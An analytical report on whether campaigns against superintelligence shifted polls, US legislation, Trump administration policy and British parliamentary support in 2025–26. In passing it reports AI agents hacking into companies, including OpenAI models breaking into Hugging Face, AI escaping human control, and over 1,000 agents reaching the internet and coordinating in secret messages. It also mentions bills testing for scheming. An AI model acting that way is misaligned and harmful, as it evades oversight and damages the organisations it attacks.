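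The few comparisons over time give different results. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18–21 September, reports rising concern, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found a similar trend in Britain after that month's warnings. But when Quinnipiac asked in March and again in late September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, the results hardly changed, with 53% expecting more harm in September. People may have become more afraid of a future catastrophe without changing their minds about the AI they already use.

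The clearest evidence of change is in polling by political group. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from around the same time, reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%. Among conservatives, it went from 45% to 44%. A 19-point rise is too large to be chance, even in groups of only 250 people. If liberals are about a quarter of the population, the rise among them would by itself add nearly five points to the national figure. The two polls were three years apart, though, so some of the rise may have come before anyone at Anthropic resigned.

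Coxon's resignation and the warnings that followed explain a rise in September 2026 better than a book published a year earlier does. They were recent, led the news, and came from people with inside knowledge of the companies. The campaigners may still have helped indirectly, because they had spent a year making the idea of extinction familiar to journalists and voters, who might otherwise have dismissed Coxon as a crank. This is plausible, but no survey has tested it.

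The effect of the news may also be temporary. In early April 2023, days after FLI published its pause letter, 69% of Americans supported a six-month pause. A few days later, YouGov asked part of its second sample the same question with the same wording, and 61% supported a pause. The gap is larger than chance would usually produce. The order of the questions may have contributed, but fading attention is an obvious possible explanation.

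### Other explanations

The rise in concern during 2025 seems to be part of a broader shift towards negative views of AI. Between March and June that year, the share of Americans who were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%. Worry about dependence on technology, the loss of human creativity and reduced face-to-face contact also rose by five points each. Campaigning about extinction is unlikely to explain the increased worry about face-to-face contact. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was 46% in April 2026.

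The same people answered all the questions, so these results are not independent of one another. If YouGov recruited an unusually gloomy sample in June, every kind of worry would have gone up. The April 2026 poll makes that less likely, since most of the new worries had persisted.

Fear for jobs, the most familiar rival explanation, fits the timing badly. In June 2025, 35% of American workers were concerned about losing their job or some of their hours or pay to AI, the same as in July 2023. The share who expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry had fallen from 48% in August 2024 to 31%. By April 2026 it had risen to 41%, while concern about extinction had barely moved. Fear for jobs explains Pew's results for young adults much better than it explains YouGov's results on extinction.

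More Americans were also using AI, but this probably explains only a small part of the rise in concern. The share who used it at least weekly rose from 28% in March 2025 to 37% in April 2026. In 2023, 63% of frequent users were worried about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used AI. Even if using AI caused that whole difference, nine more users in every hundred people would raise national concern by only about two points, and concern rose by eight points over the period. Using AI probably didn't cause the whole difference, because young people used AI more and also worried more about several other ways the world might end. By 2025, regular users had become more optimistic than other people about AI in general: in March, YouGov found that 56% of weekly users expected it to be good for society, compared with 19% of everyone else.

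The share of people who thought AI was already more intelligent than humans, or was likely to become so, fell from 60% in March 2025 to 54% in April 2026. That share should have risen if people had become more afraid because AI was visibly becoming more capable, so impressive new models don't explain the rise in concern up to that point. They may have mattered more by September, after the press had reported that AI agents had hacked into companies.

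Americans had become more worried about the harm that chatbots do to vulnerable users. In April 2026, 43% of all Americans were very concerned that AI would worsen mental health problems. In March 2025, 43% of those already concerned about AI had said the same, so the share of all Americans must have been lower. These harms might lead people to distrust AI companies and so believe worse things about their products, but it is equally possible that general distrust is driving both worries.

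The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed about 1,300 people in February and March 2026, and most of them again in June and July. Opposition to new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next decade did not rise (42% in the spring and 39% in the summer, a difference within the margin of error), so opposition to data centres evidently did not spread to AI as a whole. A survey of this size can therefore detect a large change in opinion within a few months, and if the campaigns against superintelligence had shifted opinion by as much, pollsters would probably have seen it.

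Party politics may explain why concern rose among liberals but not conservatives. The campaigners had courted both sides and won over Steve Bannon, so if their campaign had worked equally well on everyone, concern should have risen among conservatives too. Liberals had also watched Trump champion the AI industry and attack state rules on it, which gave them a new reason to distrust it. YouGov (2026) found that 18% of very liberal Americans used AI regularly, compared with 28% of very conservative ones. The campaign may still have worried some conservatives while loyalty to Trump reassured others, leaving conservatives' overall concern unchanged.

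### Experiments with the message itself

Researchers can separate the effect of a message from the effects of other news by choosing at random who reads it. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three such experiments online with 10,800 participants and published the results in the journal PNAS in 2025. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits.

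Headlines about catastrophe from AI made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as biased systems. This is evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from present problems. Participants were still much more worried about the immediate harms than about the end of humanity.

Warnings about extinction risk from AI can persuade people who read them. The 2025 campaigns had a harder task, since most Americans never read the book and those who heard about it often heard from critics too. People's answers just after reading a headline may also differ from the ones they would give a month later.

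YouGov ran a smaller test of messages in April 2023, randomly giving each of its 1,000 respondents one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause.

| What respondents read before the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| Technology leaders' call for a pause and their fears of "profound risks" | 61% | 19% |
| The same call, followed by critics' reply that it overstated the risks | 60% | 20% |

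Reading about the technology leaders' fears seems to have raised support by four points, and the critics' reply seems to have lowered it by one. But each group had only about 330 people, so a difference of seven points or less could be due to chance. The test rules out a large effect from a sentence or two of warning, but it can't show whether there was a smaller, useful effect or none at all.

### What would settle the question

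The simplest improvement would be to ask more people YouGov's question, and to ask it more often. To detect a change of two points, each poll would need about 8,000 respondents, well under half the number in YouGov's first poll of April 2023. Monthly polls would also show whether concern rose before or after a particular event, and how long it stayed up. A gap of nine months, like the one between YouGov's polls of June 2025 and April 2026, leaves too many possible causes for any change.

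Re-interviewing the same people, as Annenberg did, measures change more precisely without a bigger sample. Annenberg's margin of error for the change in opposition to data centres was 4.9 points when it compared the two surveys as a whole, but 3.6 when it compared each person's answers. A panel about extinction could also ask whether people had heard of the book, the statement or PauseAI since the last interview. If concern had risen only among those who had, that would be evidence of an effect but not proof, because people who were already growing worried would be more likely to listen to a podcast about extinction.

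Pollsters would also need to track salience, or how much an issue matters to people compared with others. Nearly half of Americans were already concerned about extinction in 2023, yet very few voters rank AI among their top issues, as Jain found. Campaigners may have more room to make AI a priority for people who are already vaguely concerned than to create new concern, and polls that ask only about concern would miss that change.

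Only a randomised trial could show whether the campaigners' material itself changes minds for long. A researcher could recruit 8,000 people, invite a random half to watch an interview with Yudkowsky or Soares, and survey everyone one month and six months later. That sample would be large enough to detect a difference of about three percentage points between the two groups. Campaigners could run a similar test by advertising only in randomly chosen towns, which would also test whether the message reaches people who had not agreed to listen to it.

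## Did the message reach the US Congress and the White House?

By late 2026 the warning about superintelligence had reached both Congress and the White House. Campaigners had briefed members of Congress and their staff, politicians in both parties had talked about losing control of AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. But Congress had passed no law limiting the development of powerful AI, and President Trump had repeatedly called the fear of extinction a hoax. Most of what politicians did in 2026 had more to do with new AI abilities, security incidents and warnings from AI companies' own staff than with the campaigns.

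### Briefings for Congress

ControlAI, the London nonprofit that campaigns for a prohibition, started briefing Congress in mid-2025. It says it had reached over 90 congressional offices by March 2026 and has now reached more than 100 "members of Congress and staff". A meeting with a junior aide counts toward both figures, so neither shows how many of the 535 members heard the argument themselves.

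ControlAI has also helped people send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials in support of a ban. If they all went to Congress, they would average about 365 per member. But most Americans have two senators and a representative, so one person could easily have sent three, and the number of senders may be closer to 65,000.

ControlAI does not support policies that leave the risk of extinction unchanged, and cites moratoriums on data centres as an example. This keeps its request to legislators simple, and also keeps the group out of the debate over data centres, the AI issue that has mattered most to American voters.

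LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that by September 2026 Senator Sanders was planning a closed briefing for members of both parties with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Tegmark had organised the October statement, so his invitation is good evidence that campaigners had access to Congress. Cotra had helped to investigate a cyberattack that July in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Her invitation suggests that legislators also wanted to know what had gone wrong in that attack.

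### What politicians said in 2025

Some members of Congress were talking about superintelligence before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* went on sale. At a hearing of the House select committee on China in June 2025, its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, argued that nobody should release AGI, American or Chinese, until it was known to be safe. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether a country might lose control of a superintelligence that the whole world would then have to deal with. In July, Sanders told the technology site Gizmodo that very knowledgeable people feared humans would be unable to control AI.

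Republicans were more likely to talk about the states, families and human nature. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a representative from Georgia, warned in June that people had "no idea what AI will be capable of" in ten years. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri told a conservative conference in early September that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist". Both doubted that the country should let AI companies do as they liked, though neither was predicting extinction.

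Vice President JD Vance seems to have read *AI 2027*, as reported. The scenario describes AI taking over AI research and, in one of its two endings, killing everyone. In May 2025 Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper by one of Douthat's earlier podcast guests, Daniel Kokotajlo. He did not give the title, but Kokotajlo was the lead author of *AI 2027*.

Reading "AI 2027" did not make Vice President JD Vance a supporter of a pause. When Ross Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on. His answer was still more open than his speech in Paris three months earlier.

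The book and the October statement can't have caused remarks that came before them. Earlier work might have prompted those remarks, including *AI 2027*, the 2023 extinction statement and the first of ControlAI's briefings. Politicians had also watched ChatGPT improve for more than two years, and some may have started thinking about the risk on their own.

### The 99–1 vote on state AI laws

Congress came close to stopping states from regulating AI in the summer of 2025. *New poll finds widespread bipartisan support among Americans for commonsense AI laws* (2025) reports that the House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill on 22 May with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the bill and said afterwards that she hadn't known the moratorium was in it.

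In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, rewrote the moratorium as a condition for money from a new $500 million broadband fund. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that it would endanger laws protecting children and musicians. At the end of June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some of those laws. She withdrew from the deal a day later because she thought the exemptions were too weak, and proposed removing the moratorium. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

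PauseAI listed the vote among the work of its first two years. It worded the claim carefully, saying that volunteers "and others" had contacted their senators and that the provision was defeated. Both statements are true, but they don't show that the calls changed any senator's vote.

Several much larger groups opposed the moratorium too:

- **Child-safety groups.** In May, Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports, the organisation led a coalition of 77 groups that asked congressional leaders to reject the ban. In its poll of 1,022 voters, 70% thought Congress should not block state AI and technology laws because this could weaken protections for children online, including 68% of Republicans.
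- **State officials.** Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress in May. Seventeen Republican governors did so in late June, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had been Trump's press secretary.
- **Populist conservatives.** Steve Bannon campaigned against the moratorium as a gift to the technology companies.

The moratorium failed because Blackburn changed her mind, and she cited technology companies' treatment of children, musicians and conservatives. Republican senators also had good reason to listen to Republican governors. A few calls from people worried about extinction may have helped slightly, but the moratorium would almost certainly have failed without those calls.

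The size of the vote is also misleading, because the 99 senators in the majority did not share a view about AI. Once it was clear that the moratorium would lose, its supporters had nothing to gain by defending it, and Cruz himself voted to remove it.

The result still mattered to people worried about extinction, because only US states were writing binding rules for frontier AI. California's SB 53 became law three months later. When Trump, Cruz and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, tried again that winter, Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, avoided taking a position. Demand Progress, which opposed the plan, reported in *As Democratic Leader Jeffries Keeps Quiet* that 70% of Democrats and 79% of independents in its own poll wanted Democratic leaders to fight it. Congress left the plan out of that year's defence bill, and Trump issued his executive order of December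 2025 instead.

### The Hawley and Blumenthal bill

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025. It is the clearest example of a serious bipartisan bill that addresses extinction risk. The bill would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing programme within 90 days, and developers of any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part. On request, they would have to hand over code, training data and the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. A company that released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

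The tests would cover loss of control, "scheming" (an AI deceiving its operators in pursuit of its own goals) and use by hostile states or terrorists. Within 360 days, the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the department would consider options including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

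MIRI would consider this far too weak, since a company could keep training larger models as long as it submitted them for testing. But it was much stronger than anything the Trump administration had proposed. A federal department would have had to tell Congress whether AI might escape human control, and the companies would have had to help it find out.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chairman was Cruz. It had not become law by December 2026.

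The autumn campaigns probably did not prompt Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. The senators introduced it three weeks before FLI published the October statement and 13 days after the book went on sale, and a bill this detailed takes longer than that to write. They had already proposed licences for advanced AI in September 2023, after the first wave of warnings. The campaigning of 2023 is therefore more likely to have prompted the bill than that of 2025, although Blumenthal also stressed more ordinary worries, such as jobs and civil liberties.

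### The executive order of June 2026

In June 2026, Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly avoided creating a licence, though at first sight it looks like a concession to the people he had ignored.

The government went further on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The department allowed them back on 1 July. OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. Seventeen months before the Anthropic withdrawal, Trump had revoked an order by Joe Biden that only required companies to report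 their test results.

AI models' growing ability to hack explains this better than campaigning does. In April Anthropic had restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at attacking software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws. Export controls are a national security tool, and the administration described its framework in terms of security. It also let the same models return within three weeks, which it would have had little reason to do if it feared extinction.

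Safety campaigners could not easily judge the framework because the White House gave an outline to a handful of companies in August and published no details. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked for the details in September, LaCasse reports, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain them.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders first targeted the data centres where companies train AI. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting new AI data centres until Congress had passed laws to protect the public. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, quotes him on the threat to "the future of humanity", while Ocasio-Cortez talked about surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills. In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, a *Wall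 Street Journal* article that spring, Sanders listed jobs, equality, connection, democracy and, last, "maybe the human race" as things that AI kills.

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and published the bill on 23 September. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

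The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause all advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it. The department would also work with the State Department on a worldwide ban.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", for instance by overthrowing the US government.

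The first definition is much broader than FLI's because it includes AI that only matches people, which most researchers would call AGI. On the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as AGI. If he was right, the bill would have banned a product people could already use.

A further clause covers even more systems. It would bar anyone from developing, owning, funding or using an AI with any one of six "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The first is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the others include deceiving humans, helping to design weapons of mass destruction and modifying its own functions.

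People who violate the proposed ban on artificial superintelligence could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty". *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, compares the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

#### Criticism of the bill

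Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued that the sponsors undermined their case when they announced the bill. They complained that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. The bill bans both abilities, so by the sponsors' own description it would outlaw the leading models of 2026. The magazine also objected that people could be guilty through recklessness, without intending to break the law.

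Casar said the bill would not pause every AI system, and he was enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs. His description of the bill is consistent with its text, since many simpler AI systems have none of the traits. But the bill goes far beyond the October statement, which left existing AI alone, and is closer to what PauseAI wants.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, opposed the idea as soon as Sanders and Casar announced it. Its president, Daniel Castro, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would deprive Americans of new medicines and lower prices (ITIF, 2026). Some people who share the sponsors' fears also had doubts. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised them for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Others told Casar that America should not pause alone without an international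 agreement. He answered that no other industry gets to set its own limits according to how much risk it is willing to take.

#### The 68% poll

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans.

The firm published the results on 9 September, a day after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, so his warning can have had little or no effect on them, though respondents did answer after a summer of alarming incidents. They had to accept or reject the pause and the ban together, and could not choose a milder option, such as the mandatory standards that voters had preferred to a ban in the AI Policy Institute's June poll. The firm's poll is good evidence that the bill's general aim did not repel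 Republican voters, but weak evidence that two-thirds of Americans support prison sentences for AI developers.

#### Why the bill appeared when it did

Sanders and Casar gave their reasons in September, mostly citing AI incidents. They said OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all admitted that their AI had escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. They also said that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had found a way onto the internet and coordinated in secret messages, and that the company took nearly two weeks to notice. The sponsors also quoted the companies' past promises to stop if their technology became unsafe. Their announcement mentioned neither the book nor the October statement.

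The incidents therefore explain the timing well, but not why Sanders chose a ban, since Congress could have responded to a hacking incident with a cybersecurity law. He had worried about losing control of AI since at least July 2025, a year before these incidents. FLI's central demand was also a ban on superintelligence, which could be lifted once its conditions were met, and PauseAI's was an immediate pause. The bill's second definition closely resembles the one in MIRI's draft treaty, which covers AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

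Campaigners had spent a year making these remedies familiar, but none of this proves that they wrote any part of the bill. The incidents seem to have created the demand for action when campaigners already had a policy ready.

### Milder proposals

Other members of Congress reacted to the same events with much less ambitious ideas.

| Bill | Announced | Sponsors | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | September 2025 | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Compulsory federal testing of the largest models |
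| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | March 2026 | Sanders (independent), Ocasio-Cortez (Democrat) | No new AI data centres until Congress passes safety laws |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September 2026 | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Ban on superintelligence, pause in advanced AI |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | September 2026 | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat), Mike Lawler (Republican) | Voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely |

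The two bills with a Republican sponsor would let companies keep building more powerful AI. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Common Dreams contrasts with the proposed ban, would not require companies to do anything.

The proposal with the best chance of passing was a safety bill from the senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans. Thune led the Senate majority, and Cruz had written the Senate's version of the state-law moratorium a year earlier. According to LaCasse, people close to the talks told Semafor that Coxon's resignation was the main motive for the bill. This is unusually direct evidence that an employee's resignation, rather than a campaign, led to the bill. Hawley demanded answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, and Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, told Common Dreams that the country needed to "pump the brakes" until it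 had rules.

The industry was also asking for legislation by then. OpenAI emailed congressional offices on 9 September to urge them to act. About 1,300 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies signed a statement asking the government to help pace AI progress, according to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

No safety law had passed when campaigning for the midterm elections ended.

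### Trump's "super intelligence"

Trump complained about the name "artificial intelligence" at an AI summit in 2025, according to The Spectator's *Trump gives the government to the machines*. He said he disliked anything artificial and wanted to change the word because "it's not artificial, it's genius."

Trump had to address the risk of extinction from AI in September 2026, after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. The next day Trump blamed unnamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He accepted that there might be guardrails but worried more about losing to China. On 14 September he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and rejected the idea that AI would destroy the world (RTL Today, *'I am the hoax buster'*, 2026).

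A week later Trump compared the warnings to those about climate change and promised that he would "only encourage" AI. He added that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies could "rein things in if we have to", according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026). He told the UN that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Before meeting Xi Jinping on 24 September, he wrote that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" (The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026)).

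By then Trump was calling all AI "super intelligence". On 29 September he ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with that term in their documents. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one. The only consultation the order cites is a social media vote in which Trump's followers preferred it to "superior intelligence". His science adviser got 60 days to draft a proper definition for Congress.

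So Trump may simply have meant that he liked AI when he made the 6 November statement reported in *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (Previty, 2026). He was not necessarily endorsing machines that outperform all humans. The change of name could still hurt campaigners. If the government calls every chatbot super intelligence, a ban on superintelligence sounds like a ban on chatbots, and pollsters will find it harder to ask about the difference.

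Trump had clearly heard the warning. He treated it as the work of activists, although the people who had forced him to respond were mostly heads and employees of AI companies.

### The midterm elections

The AI industry began preparing for the November 2026 elections more than a year ahead. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, a Democrat running for Congress who had sponsored an AI safety bill in New York's legislature. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour regulation. These were early sums rather than campaign totals, but both were far larger than any protest group's budget.

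Data centres, which use farmland, water and electricity, were the AI issue that reached most voters. Superville and Tang found politicians in both parties distancing themselves from them. By March 2026 dozens of cities and counties and about a dozen states were considering a pause in construction, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The environmental group Food & Water Watch first called for a national moratorium in October 2025, the month of FLI's statement, and most people dismissed the idea. It then spread faster than the call to ban superintelligence, probably because a county can refuse a building permit but can't stop a company in San Francisco from training a model.

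Some candidates who opposed data centres also took up the risks of AI itself. William Lawrence, a co-founder of the climate group Sunrise Movement, won the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Michigan partly by opposing data centres. After Coxon resigned, Lawrence also called for a pause on new AI models, and argued that even a 5% chance of an engineered plague, an AI-backed dictatorship or a rogue AI hacker was too high.

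Voters were wary of superintelligence too. Bryson Gillette, a firm FLI had hired in 2025, surveyed 1,000 registered voters at the end of September. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. These opinions are a poor guide to how people voted. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who wants a House select committee on AI, said AI was often the top issue when he talked to voters at home. But in The Argument's national poll in June, only 6% had named AI among their top two issues. The September news may have raised that figure, and people who talk to their congressman about AI are not typical voters.

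Sanders wants superintelligence to be an issue in the next presidential race. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he told Wu (2026) in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*. After the elections, Casar proposed a smaller step, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), which he thought some Republicans might support.

He first called for this ban a day after the evaluator METR published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research. The growth in model abilities best explains his timing, but FLI and the organisers of the red lines call had already asked governments to restrict self-improvement.

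A narrow bill would not have to define superintelligence, but it would still have to define "recursive self-improvement", a term that Reason found the larger bill uses once without a definition. AI already writes much of the code at the leading companies, so Congress would have to decide how much help from AI is too much. The bill would also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto.

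## Did it change the agenda of other governments and of the AI companies?

Campaigners against superintelligence got further in Britain than in the United States. By May 2026 ControlAI had persuaded 125 British legislators to sign a warning about superintelligence, and in September more than 70 MPs and peers backed a ban. The government refused to support the ban. By December it had still not produced its promised AI bill, but it was seeking some powers over AI developers and an international agreement to keep humans in control of AI. The heads of the leading AI companies had mostly ignored the campaigns of 2025, but in September 2026 several called for a slowdown. AI incidents, staff warnings and new AI abilities explain most of the change in the positions of the government and the company heads, though campaigners probably influenced what British politicians asked for.

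### How ControlAI recruits legislators

ControlAI had no contacts in the British Parliament when it began asking for meetings in September 2024. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes the method of the team she leads:

1. Write to as many legislators as possible, without an introduction, and ask for a meeting.
2. Explain in person that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction and that nobody knows how to control it.
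3. Ask the legislator to sign a public statement.
4. Suggest something to do next, such as questioning a minister, speaking in a debate or proposing an amendment.

She now mentions the last step early because one parliamentarian interrupted her to ask what a person was supposed to do about such a huge problem.

MPs and their staff had warned ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but the group kept the word. By February 2026 García Martínez had held 140 introductory briefings, 126 with politicians and 14 with staff alone. About half of those politicians signed the statement, according to ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026).

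The number of signatories passed 100 around December 2025 and reached 125 by 5 May 2026. Of those, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The first 100 signatures took 12 to 15 months, depending on the start date used, which is seven or eight a month. The next 25 came at about five a month. García Martínez thinks support began to spread by itself after the first 40 or 50 signatures, as supporters introduced their colleagues, but the totals don't show it speeding up.

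### What the signatories agreed to

ControlAI's British statement is milder than its briefings. Signatories begin by noting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads "have stated" that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. They did so in the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, and a politician could accept that fact while thinking the scientists were wrong. The signatories then praise specialised AI for science and medicine, declare that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI.

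The statement that 125 legislators signed doesn't ask for a ban or commit them to vote for anything. The Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, so a Labour MP who signed was asking the government to keep that promise. The signatures are good evidence that legislators were willing to express concern about superintelligence publicly, but they don't show how many wanted to prohibit it.

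### How the campaign compares with others

lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns on the Effective Altruism Forum, and called it one of the fastest and cheapest they had found. They chose the campaigns for variety and recorded how many supporters each one recruited, how long it took and how many staff it had.

The comparison is not independent. Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI supplied much of the data and commented on a draft. The authors disclose all this and publish enough figures for readers to check the claim about speed. The table counts only supporters at Westminster, and the yearly averages are calculated from the authors' totals.

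| Campaign | Westminster supporters | Period | Average per year | What supporters did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate law) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | Signed a parliamentary motion |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 | Backed a referendum |
| ControlAI | 93 MPs and peers | 16 months | 70 | Signed the statement on AI |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 45 | Backed a specific bill |
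| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 MPs | 3 years | 17 | Signed open letters |

ControlAI gained supporters quickly, but two of these campaigns were quicker. Measured from September 2024, when García Martínez says the meetings began, ControlAI's average falls to 56 supporters a year, not far above Zero Hour's. The People's Pledge recruited MPs more than twice as fast as ControlAI, since only about half of ControlAI's 93 supporters were MPs.

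ControlAI compares better with Friends of the Earth and the People's Pledge after accounting for staff and circumstances. It had about three people working on Parliament, while Friends of the Earth had well over a hundred employees and a coalition of a hundred organisations. The People's Pledge started with 61% of the public on its side, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. When ControlAI began, hardly any legislator anywhere had taken a public position on extinction from AI.

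The two faster campaigns also produced results. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act three and a half years after the Big Ask began, and Britain held its referendum on the EU. ControlAI's signatures had not yet led to a law.

The authors also found that personal briefings worked far better than mass emails. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which the authors credit with only five to ten signatures, at best one per thousand emails. This suggests that the much larger number of messages the group has helped Americans send to their representatives may also have little effect.

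Companies mostly lobbied ministers rather than backbenchers. Official records list at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with roughly one with ControlAI. This isn't a like-for-like comparison, because ControlAI was targeting backbenchers, but ministers decide whether the government introduces a bill.

### From a debate to a bill

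The House of Lords debated AI risks twice in January 2026. On 29 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked the government to propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. His speech in Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, begins with thanks to ControlAI for its support, which is unusually direct evidence of a campaign's influence.

Lord Hunt's best precedent was the committee led by Mary Warnock, which proposed that scientists should not experiment on human embryos beyond 14 days. At the time, nobody could keep an embryo alive for more than two days. Britain set a moral limit before the technology reached it, and other countries followed. However, nobody has a test for how close an AI system is to superintelligence that is as simple as measuring an embryo's age.

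Other peers were divided. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term, because Trump would block it. Lord Tarassenko, who sits with no party, had consulted colleagues at the government's AI Security Institute and concluded that nobody could enforce a moratorium. He wanted the government to consult on regulating AGI instead, and to weigh the pros and cons of forcing companies to let the institute test their models. The institute currently tests them only by voluntary agreement.

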